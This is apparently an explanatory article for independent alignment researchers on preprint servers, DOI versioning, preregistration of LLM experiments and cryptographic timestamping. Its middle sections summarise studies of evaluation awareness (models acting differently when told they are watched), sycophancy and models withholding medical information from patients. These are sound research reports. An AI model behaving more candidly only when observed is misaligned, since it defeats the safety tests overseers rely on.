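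SocArXiv introduced a new policy in March 2026. Its director, Philip Cohen, wrote that the policy should protect readers from "slop" without taking up too much time on each paper, and also help "the many independent researchers who want to meet scholarly standards" but need guidance. SocArXiv will still rely on human judgement instead of automated detectors, and Cohen did not promise perfectly consistent decisions. He referred people with machine-written papers to aiXiv, which accepts them. SocArXiv might suit an alignment researcher's study of how office workers respond to a deceptive chatbot, but a study of the chatbot's internal computations would fit better in another repository.

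A newcomer does not need an endorsement or an institutional affiliation to post on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum was closer to arXiv, at least under its 2021 rules, because a newcomer needed a member's support.

| Place | What a first-time author needs | Who screens |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, computer science | An endorsement; for review and position papers, prior acceptance by a journal or conference | Volunteer moderators and staff, with software that flags papers |
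| Zenodo | An account and something that counts as research | Software and moderators without subject expertise |
| OSF's general preprint server | Closed to new papers | Nobody, since it takes no new papers |
| SocArXiv | A linked ORCID account and a social science topic | Its own moderators, by human judgement |
| LessWrong | A first post that meets the site's standards | Site moderators |
| Alignment Forum (2021 rules) | Membership, or a member who promotes the post from LessWrong | Existing members |

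### Do the rules shut out unaffiliated authors?

Critics object that endorsement depends on whom an author knows. arXiv advises newcomers to choose an endorser they know personally, such as a thesis adviser or another professor in their department. Someone without a department has to ask strangers. When the January rule came in, a commenter called mindcrime wrote on a technology forum that he understood and supported arXiv's reasons but was distressed by how much harder a first submission would become for independent researchers.

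An independent researcher made a formal complaint that same month and later published it on Zenodo as *Open Letter* (2026). The researcher had asked arXiv to let newcomers without an endorser submit provisionally, with arXiv's staff reviewing the paper. According to the letter, arXiv didn't respond to the substance, and when the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv answered that it could not make exceptions. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but provisional submission is a serious proposal because it would remove the need for personal contacts.

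It would also give arXiv's staff more papers to read, and they already have too many. Monthly submissions rose from about 15,000 in 2020 to more than 30,000 for the first time in March 2026, according to Times Higher Education. arXiv has nearly 30 staff, and volunteers do much of the screening. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the number of papers held for a closer look has grown even faster than the rejection rate.

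According to Ginsparg, submissions now take longer to read. A moderator used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and could often spot a hopeless paper at a glance because its author plainly didn't know the field. Now the abstract and individual paragraphs look reasonable, so the moderator has to follow the argument to find that steps are missing or that the conclusion never returns to the claims in the introduction. Ginsparg also told Singh that the increase comes mainly from new submitters, while long-standing authors behave much as before. If he is right, a check on first-time authors targets the correct group, but it also affects every honest newcomer.

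Smaller archives report similar pressure. engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineering, posted nearly 1,200 papers in 2025, up from about 640 the year before. Its moderators declined roughly half of all submissions after a surge of AI-generated papers around the middle of the year. They had to judge submissions more strictly and planned to recruit more volunteers in 2026.

These figures are good evidence that arXiv needs some filter for newcomers, but not that the filter should be a personal endorsement. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people", but neither he nor the critics estimate how many competent authors give up because nobody answers their emails. Without that estimate, no one can tell how much harm the rule does. A trial of provisional submission in a single category would help, because arXiv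 could count how many unendorsed papers its moderators would have accepted and how many hours they spent checking them.

Authors who fail to get an arXiv endorsement can still publish elsewhere. arXiv reminds them that they can use their own website or submit to a journal, and Zenodo also gives papers a permanent identifier. But they lose arXiv's audience, including the people who compile catalogues of safety research from it. For unknown authors, missing those readers may matter more than anything the repository does with their files.

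### Versions, changes and deletions

When the administrator publishes her paper on Zenodo, the repository registers two DOIs, one for that version and one for all versions of the paper. If she finds a mistake in her results table in June and publishes a corrected version, Zenodo registers a third DOI for the correction. The DOI for all versions stays the same. According to The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, it now leads to the corrected paper.

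A critic who says that a table is wrong should cite the DOI of the version that contains it. If the critic writes in May and cites the DOI for all versions, and a new version corrects the table in June, anyone who follows the link after that will find a correct table and may think the critic careless. The DOI for all versions is better for mentioning the project in general, because it takes readers to the latest text. The two kinds of DOI look alike because Zenodo deliberately leaves version numbers out of them. *What is DOI versioning?* explains that a DOI must never change, whereas the way a piece of software is numbered might. The connection between versions is stored in the metadata attached to each record, where search tools can read it.

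Versioning used to be the main way to correct a file after publication on Zenodo. In December 2025, OpenAIRE, a European open-science organisation, announced in *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025) that for 30 days after publication, the author can also change the files in a record, or delete the whole record, without asking anyone. OpenAIRE gives the example of a researcher who uploads a data file with missing variables and notices a few days later. Since April 2026, authors who change the files of a published record also see how many days they have left to publish the change, according to Guglielmetto-Chaleard's *Latest platform improvements and updates* (2026).

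The file under a DOI can therefore apparently change during the first month. *Can I edit records after they have been published?*, a page of Zenodo's help site, describes changing the files as an edit to the existing record. Zenodo registers new DOIs for new versions, and an edit isn't a new version, so the replacement presumably keeps the old DOI. This lets an author replace a wrong draft, but two readers who download the paper on different days that month could have different texts with the same DOI. The Turing Way's advice that a version DOI points to one fixed thing is safe to rely on only after the month is over.

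For 30 days after publishing a Zenodo record, an author can replace its files herself. After that, she has to publish a new version. A record dated 2 March therefore doesn't by itself prove that the present file was there on 2 March. If she wants to show what she had written by that date, she can record a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, somewhere else on the same day.

The depositor can change the metadata at any time, including the title and the list of authors. Most people use this to correct a misspelt name, but the title and authors shown on a three-year-old record may not be the original ones. The paper's title page is better evidence of both, because it is part of the file rather than the metadata.

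According to *Can I delete my record after publishing?* (2026), an author can remove a Zenodo record herself while it is less than 30 days old. After that, she has to send a short justification, which Zenodo's support team reviews. In either case Zenodo leaves a "tombstone", a placeholder page at the old address, so anyone who follows a citation learns that a record existed and is gone. A reader who wanted to know what the paper claimed would need somebody's copy.

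### When the repository itself changes

A permanent link also depends on the organisation that maintains it. OSF has been popular since 2012 as a place to keep a study's plan, data, code and drafts in one project. According to the Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing*, nobody will be able to create a new project, or add a component to an existing one, from 16 November 2026. All projects will become read-only after 19 February 2027.

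OSF is changing because keeping it as it was would have required $4 million to $5 million a year for several years, which the nonprofit didn't expect to raise. Public projects will remain readable and downloadable, and their DOIs will keep working indefinitely. The nonprofit expects to remove private projects at some point and intends to give 12 months' notice. An author with unpublished data in a private project should move it or make it public well before then.

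OSF will keep its registry of study plans and its community preprint servers. A researcher can still preregister an experiment on OSF, but she will have to put the resulting data and code somewhere else, such as Zenodo, and link them to the plan. The Center for Open Science recommends this arrangement. It makes sense financially, but it gives an independent researcher more to look after, because she has to keep the links between the two services correct.

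arXiv has been making changes as well. It left Cornell University on 1 July 2026 to become a nonprofit in its own right, partly to make fundraising easier, and it has arranged for two outside preservation services to protect its collection. None of these organisations has announced that it will delete public work. Still, OSF's users have learned that a free service can keep its promise about old files and withdraw the tools they relied on for new ones. An author who cares about a paper should keep her own copy and deposit it in more than one place.

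### Preprint suites

A researcher with more to share than a single paper may publish a preprint suite, a set of linked records. The administrator could start one in an afternoon by depositing her model's answers as a dataset, her scripts as software and her paper as a preprint, each with its own DOI. In each record's metadata, she would enter the DOIs of the others and state how they are related, for instance that the paper uses this dataset. If she had preregistered the experiment, she would link the plan too. Some authors add a short overview to show readers where to start.

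A suite of this kind makes checking much easier. A reader can download the model's answers and count how often the reasoning changed, or run the scripts to see whether they reproduce the figures in the table. If the second paper builds on the first, she can see which version it used and whether a later correction to the first affects the second. A university group gets some of this scrutiny from colleagues before it publishes, but an author who works alone has to invite it from strangers, and the best way to do so is to deposit a complete set of files.

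However, the links prove very little. Zenodo's moderators don't test whether the code runs or whether the data came from the experiment in the paper, so a record with a software DOI can contain a script that doesn't run. A reader who sees a paper, a dataset and a code archive with matching titles may assume that somebody has compared them, but possibly only the author has opened all three.

Self-citation can make a series of papers look better supported than it is. Suppose the ninth paper in a series claims that a certain training method prevents deception, and cites the fourth for the proof. The fourth paper's proof rests on an assumption, for which it cites the second. The second calls the assumption plausible and refers readers to the ninth for evidence. Every reference leads to a real document with a DOI, but nothing outside the series supports the claim. Most readers won't spend the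 hour or two it would take to discover this.

Citing one's own work is normal, since a researcher who pursues a question for years has to refer to her earlier results, and in a small field there may be nobody else to cite. Self-citation becomes a problem when the chain of citations never reaches an experiment, a proof or another person's findings. Some authors build such chains on purpose. Ginsparg told Singh about surveys without content and groups of authors who cite each other to raise their citation counts, and Abalkina's research found a rise in preprints submitted partly to increase citations. These findings concern science in general, and nobody has measured how common the practice is in alignment research.

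Volume is harder to judge. One author reports 57 preprints on Zenodo in about two and a half months, or roughly five a week. A language model may have helped write them. The author may also have spent years filling notebooks before deciding to publish everything at once, or may give a lemma, a definition or a negative result its own record where a laboratory would put ten of them into one article. Zenodo has no rule against any of this. Advocates of open science have long asked researchers to publish their intermediate steps, but readers can't tell from the number of preprints whether the ideas are good.

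A reader can estimate from the number how much work it would take to find out. At two hours a paper, reading the series once would take 114 hours, or nearly three working weeks, not counting time to run any code. Hardly anyone will do this for an author they don't know. Referees rarely agree to read more than a few papers at a time, and an endorser sees only the one the author sends. A series of this size can therefore go unexamined for years without anyone deciding to ignore it.

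If the author spread his 57 deposits evenly, about 22 of them were less than a month old on the day he finished, and he could still have replaced or deleted their files under the 30-day window. Anyone citing the series that week would have cited a collection in which more than a third of the papers could still change. Counting DOIs would also overstate the number of papers, because Zenodo registers two for every first deposit. The 57 papers would therefore have 114 DOIs before any corrections.

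An author in this position can help himself more than any repository can. He could choose the one result he would most like a specialist to check and deposit it with the data and code it needs, in a form that makes sense without the other 56 papers. A reader of the whole series can pick its most important claim and follow the references to see whether they lead outside the author's own work. If they do, she has something she can test in an afternoon. If they only lead back into the series, she can reasonably stop and ask the author what supports the claim.

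## Filing a study plan in advance

A deposited paper contains what its author chose to report once the work was over. Readers can't tell how many other analyses she tried, or whether she expected the result, unless she put her plan on record before she started.

A study plan filed in advance, or preregistration, usually states the researcher's hypothesis, the data she will collect and the test she will apply. It is public and dated, and she can't alter the version she filed. A preprint is written after the study and contains the results. A dated claim, such as a forum post predicting that models will behave better when observed, shows that somebody had the idea by a certain day, but it doesn't commit that person to a particular test.

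A registered report adds peer review to an ordinary preregistration. The researcher submits the plan to a journal, and referees read it. Before anyone knows the results, the journal decides whether to publish the study.

Medicine adopted the practice early. ClinicalTrials.gov, an American trial register, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, as Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Psychology followed after researchers found that many of its published results didn't hold up. In a large 2015 project to repeat earlier studies, 97% of the originals had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did. Machine learning came later. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) proposed a short template for people who build predictive models and studied how machine-learning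 researchers used it.

### Why the number of comparisons matters

Suppose that telling a model it has a reader makes no difference to its answers, and a database administrator who doesn't know this tests for an effect. She tries four wordings of her prompt and measures five things about the answers, such as their length and how often they include an expression of doubt, which gives her 20 comparisons.

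Under the usual 5% threshold, each comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck and a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all 20 show nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one effect that doesn't exist.

Her comparisons would overlap, because longer answers have more room to admit doubt, so the true figure would be below 64%, though probably still well above 5%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. At 0.25% per comparison, the overall risk is just under 5%. But readers can make this correction only if they know that there were 20 comparisons. If the paper mentions only the one that worked, they will assume the risk was 5%.

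Trying different analyses until one reaches statistical significance is called p-hacking. Some people do it deliberately, while others convince themselves at each step that the new analysis is more sensible than the last. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, cite Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, which became famous for findings like the claim that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until something significant appeared, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

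Experiments on language models give researchers even more choices. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. She crossed nine models with three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed no anchoring, some showed the reverse, and others showed a stronger effect than people usually do. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. The demonstration doesn't settle whether language models anchor, and Vaccaro doesn't claim it does.

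### Registering a plan on OSF

The administrator can file her plan on OSF, which is closing its project workspace but keeping its registry. She first chooses a template. Steno Aarhus' tutorial *Preregistration at Open Science Framework (OSF)* says the general one suits many projects, and there is an open-ended form for studies that fit none of the others. She then enters her hypothesis, methods and analysis, and attaches her prompts and scripts.

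When the researcher submits the plan, she either makes it public at once or embargoes it, which keeps it private for up to four years. According to OSF's *Submit Your Draft Registration*, only public registrations can have a DOI. After submission, she can't edit or delete the registration, as OSF explains in *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*, but she can withdraw it, which leaves basic metadata behind.

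A researcher who has to change the plan files an update. Researchers should justify every change, according to the Center for Open Science's *Preregistration Essentials*. According to OSF's *Registration Files*, updates don't cover attached files, so a corrected prompt file has to go into a new registration or onto a service such as Zenodo, with a link.

In her paper, she should also report what she planned, what she did instead and why, and whether the change affects the result. Some authors keep a separate record of changes. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a study of people's views on chatbot privacy, the researchers posted a "Statement of Transparent Changes" on OSF that lists what they modified and when.

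An embargo protects an unfinished idea from competitors, but it also prevents readers from comparing the plan with the paper. The preregistration for *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence, was still under embargo when the paper appeared. The paper lists eight deviations from the registered rules and six corrections to the registered code, but outsiders have to trust that the list is complete until the embargo ends. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) handles this better. Its fourth study is under embargo until July 2027, but the paper includes a promise to lift the embargo as soon as the new version is online.

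An embargo also makes it possible for an author to privately register five plans with incompatible predictions and cite only the one that turned out to be right. The other four would become public when their embargoes ended, perhaps four years later, or the author could withdraw them and leave little more than their titles visible. A plan that is public from the first day is therefore more useful to readers.

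### An example plan

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to answer differently when there are signs that it is being tested. It matters for alignment because a safety test is supposed to predict ordinary behaviour. If a model is more candid only when its prompt mentions an observer, a test with such a prompt will overstate how candid the model usually is.

The administrator's plan for testing this could fit on one page.

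| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model's written reasoning mentions a colleague's suggestion more often when the prompt says that researchers will read it than when the prompt says that nobody will. |
| Questions | 400 multiple-choice questions from a named public dataset, listed by item number. Each includes "A colleague thinks the answer is B", or whichever letter marks a chosen wrong answer. |
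| Prompts | Version 1 begins "Researchers will read your reasoning." Version 2 begins "Nobody will read your reasoning." The rest is identical, and the plan gives it in full. |
| Model version | One named open model, with the hash of its weights file, set to choose the most probable next word each time. |
| Sample size | Each question once with each prompt, 800 answers in all. No further questions after the first results. |
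| Outcome | A script checks whether the reasoning contains the word "colleague". |
| Exclusion rule | A question drops out if either answer lacks a final choice. If more than 40 questions drop out, the test is inconclusive. |
| Analysis | One two-sided McNemar test at the 5% threshold. Any other analysis is exploratory. |
| Earlier trials | Three prompt wordings on 20 other questions, with all the results attached. |

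The McNemar test uses only the questions on which the two prompts lead to different outcomes. Suppose there are 80 of these, a fifth of her sample of 400. If the prompt made no difference, about 40 would go each way. The result is significant if at least 50 go the same way. With this sample size and rate of disagreement, she has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a little over six percentage points.

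Both prompts mention a reader, so an effect can't come just from adding a sentence about reading. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) has one condition in which the prompt says that university researchers are monitoring the session, and another in which it says that researchers are the audience but are not monitoring anything. The second condition helps separate the effect of an audience from that of surveillance. The administrator could add such a condition, but she would have to register it as a further comparison.

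Her plan can't settle whether the model "believes" the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, trained on the internal activity of six models, could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Multiple-choice questions look like a test whatever the first sentence says, so the model may respond to both versions as if it were being tested, which could explain a finding of no difference.

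### What preregistration changed in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology, all those published by November 2018, with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

A rate of 96% is hard to believe as a record of all the research psychologists did, because nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study large enough to confirm it. But Scheel and colleagues didn't assign researchers to one format or the other. People may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to repeat someone else's study, which would lower the share of positive results even if the format had no effect. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible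 factor in the difference, which seems about right. Two years later, O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, still saw relatively little evidence on whether the format worked as intended.

The case for ordinary preregistration is weaker. An earlier comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered psychology papers and 79% of the others, with median effect sizes of 0.16 and 0.36. Even that preregistered group included some registered reports. The smaller gap makes sense, because a journal that has accepted a plan has to publish a disappointing result, while a researcher who has only preregistered a study can leave one unpublished.

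### Preregistered AI safety studies

Preregistration is rare in AI safety. A few arXiv searches found four preregistered safety studies from 2025 and 2026, though a fuller search would probably find more. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

Gringras's own study is one of the four. He works outside the large labs but has an institution, Harvard. He asked whether a model's safety scores change when developers wrap it in a scaffold, software that organises how the model handles a task. He tested six models on four benchmarks, with and without three kinds of scaffold, and analysed 60,112 answers. Before collecting data, he registered that he would treat any average difference within two percentage points as negligible.

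Two scaffolds stayed within the two-point margin. The third, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. Much of this drop may be an artefact, since splitting the question often removed the multiple-choice options. Because Gringras had registered the margin in advance, readers know he didn't choose it after seeing that two of the scaffolds would pass.

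The plan also lets readers see which predictions failed. Gringras expected one scaffold to make models refuse more harmless requests, but the data didn't confirm this. He also expected no change on a benchmark of truthful answers and found large changes. His list of deviations from the plan includes a wrongly set output limit, a sixth model and a statistical method that differs from the registered one.

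The most serious change concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gringras found that the questions he had registered as a sycophancy test measured factual knowledge about AI instead. He added proper sycophancy questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control. A referee for a registered report might have caught the faulty test, which a registry would have accepted without comment.

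*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) shows why readers should open the registration themselves. Fukui, a psychiatrist in Kyoto, simulated conversations among groups of ten AI agents. Giving more of the agents a safety instruction reduced harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. The abstract describes "four preregistered studies", but according to the methods section, the first study, which produced this reversal, was exploratory and was not preregistered. The main experiment confirmed none of the four hypotheses that a pilot had suggested, and the reversal was a surprise.

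The finding may still be true. Fukui registered the three later studies, and the last found the English effect in all three model families but the Japanese effect in only some. But people who read only the abstract will give the original result more credit than its design justifies.

The other two papers disclose substantial departures from their plans. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. The plan was to give every main-run answer a structured score and exclude pilot data. Only 245 of the 3,600 main-run answers received such a score, and 540 of the 785 scores came from a pilot. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) concerns a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The researchers had registered a hypothesis that human and AI judges would differ.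 They collected the data but didn't analyse the comparison, which they considered less central to the paper. Readers know about the hypothesis only because of the registration and the list of deviations.

### When an experiment takes minutes

Recruiting 400 volunteers for a study takes weeks and leaves payment records. The administrator can collect her 800 answers on her own computer in an evening without anyone else knowing. She could try 20 versions in a week, register the one that worked, wait a day and run it again. OSF would record the real registration date and prevent changes to the plan. The date would prove that the plan existed by then, but not that she had no results yet.

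Even when researchers are honest, the registration record can't rule out that they had already run the experiment. Formal data collection for *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* began on the day the study was registered. According to the paper, collection started after registration was complete, and the pilot data stayed separate. There is no reason to doubt this, but an outsider couldn't distinguish it from a rerun of a finished experiment.

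Vaccaro argues that preregistration matters more when experiments are cheap, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. She is replying to Horton and fellow economists, who couldn't see much benefit in it when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Her template requires authors to confirm that they haven't begun collecting data, and to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether the results shaped the hypothesis.

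Vaccaro is right about the need, but her remedy works mainly for people who would have been honest anyway. It makes them count their trials, which many would otherwise forget to do. She accepts that others can lie but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. That is plausible when a company or co-author has logs of the earlier runs, but much less plausible for someone working alone with a downloaded model.

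Thomas and colleagues propose a stronger remedy, which is to test a model that doesn't exist yet, so that the researcher can't have tried her prompts on it in advance. She develops the prompts on current models, registers the complete procedure with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the test on the first qualifying model released.

Thomas and colleagues checked this on two tasks where they knew there was no effect. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The team tried 11 setups on 20 models and looked for setups that produced a false effect. With the next model, 17 of 23 false effects disappeared on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries. The team also registered the procedure on 25 March 2026 and waited for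 the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, which came out six days later. With that model, six of seven false effects disappeared.

The diary figure of 73% is less impressive than it looks, because chance alone would produce a similar one. The team counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Someone tossing a coin 100 times would get at least 53 heads in about 31% of attempts, so about 69% of such flukes would disappear on the next try. Only two of the 44 cases reached 59%, the paper's threshold for statistical significance. The diary task may therefore show mostly that flukes tend to disappear in fresh data, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence that a prompt carefully tuned to one model will fail on the next.

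The wait for a new model is short, at least while companies release them so often. For someone registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait would have been 10.3 days. The method particularly suits unaffiliated researchers because they can't use a large lab's next model before release, while the lab's employees may be able to. It doesn't suit claims about one particular model. If a researcher claims that a model hides its reasoning, a different result on its successor doesn't refute the claim.

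A researcher making a claim about an existing model could ask somebody else to run the test. This catches coding errors and invented data. It does little against p-hacking, because a prompt she selected for its result will probably produce the same result on another computer. To guard against that, the other person has to contribute something she hasn't seen.

Held-back prompts would test whether a researcher's effect depends on the prompts she chose. Before she registers her plan, a colleague writes 400 new questions and several paraphrases of the two opening sentences, and keeps them private until the plan is public. The effect should disappear on the new questions if it depended on her original ones, and on the paraphrases if it depended on her exact wording. Someone who works alone has a harder time finding a colleague who won't share the prompts early. If she can't find one, she can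 at least register all 20 versions of her experiment and report every result.

### Should a journal require it?

In 2026, a reader asked the editors of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for mostly theoretical work, whether it would accept experimental papers based on their design, to reduce publication bias. One editor considered this a low priority because the journal's foundational topics seemed less vulnerable to that bias than experimental psychology. He expected the experiments to be numerical, and compared accepting them this way to preregistering numerical mathematics.

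Another reader suggested that something like registered reports could be valuable for expensive computational experiments. He also worried about selective reporting on both sides, since researchers who promote AI capabilities may publish only successes, and critics accuse safety researchers of picking the most alarming failures. The editor agreed that selective reporting was a problem but thought only compulsory preregistration would stop it, and if one journal required it, authors could submit to another. He also thought a requirement would be very cumbersome for exploratory science, and feasible only for cases such as late-stage medical trials or a major dispute that needs a decisive experiment.

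The editor is right about exploratory work. Researchers who are exploring a new model to see what it does have no hypothesis to register, and a compulsory form would encourage them to make one up. Vaccaro answers that they can explore freely if they label the work exploratory, and then register a second study to confirm anything surprising. This is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the editor's problem that some authors prefer a journal with fewer rules.

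The reader's suggestion avoids most of these objections, because a journal can offer registered reports without requiring them. Registered reports make the most sense for expensive experiments. A researcher with a $50,000 grant for one training run can't secretly repeat the run 20 times and register the best version, so her plan is more believable than the administrator's. She also gains more from early review, since a referee who finds a faulty measure before the run may keep her from wasting the whole grant.

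## What a dated record proves

OSF dates the study plans registered with it, so readers don't have to take the author's word for the date. Most ideas in alignment research never go through a registry. They first appear in a draft, a piece of code or a forum thread. An author who later sees a similar idea in someone else's paper may want to show that hers is older. Whether readers should believe her depends mostly on who set the date and what it would take to change it.

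### Six ways to date a claim

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Record | Who vouches for the date | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| A date typed in the document | The author | Type a different date |
| A commit in a code repository | The author | Choose the date when saving the change |
| A forum post | The site's operator | Edit an old post so that a new claim appears under the old date |
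| An archived web page | The archive's operator | Alter the saved copy, which only the operator or an intruder can do |
| A repository deposit | The repository's staff | Replace the file while the rules still allow it |
| A hash in a public blockchain | The many people who maintain the chain | Make two files with the same hash, or rewrite the chain |

A commit is a saved set of changes in Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. Its name, date and long hash make it look official, but Git doesn't check the name. Git's manual also lists an option that overrides the author's date and a setting that overrides the second date, which normally records when someone added the change to the project. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* mentions that the history of the Go programming language begins with a commit attributed to Brian Kernighan and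 dated 1972, decades before Go existed. That commit was a tribute to a famous example program of his and presumably misled nobody, but an author could just as easily backdate a commit by eight months without raising suspicion.

Commits become better evidence once other people have copies. Each commit includes the hash of the one before it, so an author who inserts a new commit into last year's history changes every later hash, and anyone who had already copied the project can see the difference. If nobody had copied it, the author can rebuild the whole history with any dates she likes.

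A forum sets the date of a post, but the author can usually edit the text later. If a post from 2024 contains a sentence that closely matches a result from 2026, a reader needs to know whether the sentence was there in 2024. A reply that quoted the sentence the week the post appeared would be good evidence that it was, because the commenter had no reason to invent it.

Saving the page in a web archive deals with later edits, but the reader then has to trust the archive. In January 2026 the operator of archive.today began using visitors' computers to attack a small blog by Jani Patokallio. Heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that Wikipedia's editors, while discussing how to respond, found evidence that the operator had also altered archived pages, apparently to discredit Patokallio. The altered pages were copies of a third party's blog post that Patokallio had mentioned,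 according to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today*. English Wikipedia had used the site almost 700,000 times and decided to stop, according to Mitchsavl's *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (2026).

The Internet Archive, which has no connection with archive.today, has some protection against changes of this kind. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes how a developer anchored the hashes of 750 million of the archive's files in the Bitcoin blockchain. If anyone, including the archive's staff, changed one of those files now, a reader could detect it.

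A deposit on Zenodo is good evidence because CERN, which runs Zenodo, has no stake in who thought of an alignment idea first. The main weakness is that depositors can replace files for 30 days.

The order in the table isn't strict. For example, a forum post that a dozen people quoted the same day is better evidence than a copy in an obscure archive. An author can also use several methods at once, so that a forger would have to deceive or bribe several unrelated organisations.

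### The origin of digital timestamps

The idea of dating a file by its hash goes back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991). Haber and Stornetta began with the paper laboratory notebook, which a scientist writes in daily, leaving no blank pages, and has a notary stamp from time to time. Because the pages are numbered and sewn in, tampering tends to leave marks. A digital file can be changed without leaving such marks, so they looked for a way to date the data itself.

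Haber and Stornetta saw four problems with the obvious solution, a service that keeps a dated copy of every document. The service could read private documents, it would need a great deal of storage, it might lose or damage a file, and it could agree to give a client a false date.

A timestamping service can date a document without receiving it or storing anything, because the client sends only a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find two files with the same hash. The service adds the date to the hash, signs the result and returns it as a certificate.

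Haber and Stornetta made false dates harder by linking the certificates, so that each includes data from the one before it. Suppose the service issues certificate 501 on Monday and 502 on Tuesday, and on Friday a client offers money for a certificate with Monday's date. The new certificate would have to fit between 501 and 502, but the owner of 502 already has a certificate that includes data from 501. The service could still invent a chain of false certificates long enough to exhaust anyone who tried to check it. In *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, Mike Just later described a collusion attack on the scheme and warned that a protocol can fail even when its hash function is secure.

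In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) proposed combining many hashes into one and printing it in a newspaper, as a simpler way to involve more witnesses. Suppose four people submit the hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The service hashes *a* and *b* together to get *p*, and *c* and *d* together to get *q*. It then hashes *p* and *q* together to get *r*, and prints only *r*.

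The first person keeps her file, *b* and *q*. Years later she can compute *a* from the file, *p* from *a* and *b*, and *r* from *p* and *q*. If her *r* matches the one in the newspaper, the file existed when that issue went to press. To change the date, a forger would have to alter the copies in every library. This arrangement is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree. With *N* files, each person keeps about log₂ *N* other hashes, which is only 20 for a million files.

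### Timestamping a file today

OpenTimestamps is a free service that uses the Bitcoin blockchain in place of the newspaper. The blockchain is a public list of transactions, grouped into blocks, and people all over the world keep copies of it. The database administrator could use OpenTimestamps to date her claim that a model reasons more openly when its prompt mentions a reader.

1. She writes the claim in a file and computes the file's hash with SHA-256, a standard hash function. The hash is 64 characters long. On the OpenTimestamps website her browser does this, so the file stays on her computer.
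2. The software sends the hash to "calendar" servers. They combine it with other people's hashes in a tree and put the top hash in a Bitcoin transaction.
3. She gets a small proof file. At first it refers to the calendar servers for the rest of the proof. A few hours later, once the transaction is in a block, she can upgrade the proof so that it contains every step from her file to that block.
4. She keeps both files exactly as they are. If she opens the claim in a word processor and saves it again, the hash may change and the proof will no longer fit.
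5. When she is ready, she publishes both files. Anyone can compute the hash of the claim, repeat the steps in the proof and check that the result is in the block.

OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* lists four default calendars, which rely on donations and don't require registration. The upgrade in step 3 is worth doing because the proof will then work even if all four shut down.

Peter Todd, the Bitcoin developer who created the service, gives the example of a file containing only the words "Hello World!", which anyone can trace to block 358,391, dated 28 May 2015. Changing a single character would change the hash, so the steps would no longer lead to that block. Todd says the time in a block is very likely right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. That is precise enough to show which of two papers came first if they appeared weeks apart, but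 not if they were posted on the same afternoon.

The administrator could also skip the blockchain and post the hash on LessWrong, where the site's operator and any readers who notice the post can vouch for the date. If the claim is short, she should add a line of random characters to the file before computing the hash. Otherwise somebody could find out what she wrote by hashing likely wordings until one matched.

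### Why MD5 is weaker than SHA-256

Zenodo displays a hash next to each file, computed with an older function called MD5. MD5 is still adequate for checking whether a download arrived intact, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest author, who can prepare two different files with the same hash before publishing either.

An MD5 hash has 128 bits and a SHA-256 hash has 256. If both functions were ideal, finding two files with the same hash would take about 2^64 attempts with MD5 and 2^128 with SHA-256. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her co-authors found a much faster way to do this for MD5, but nobody has published one for SHA-256.

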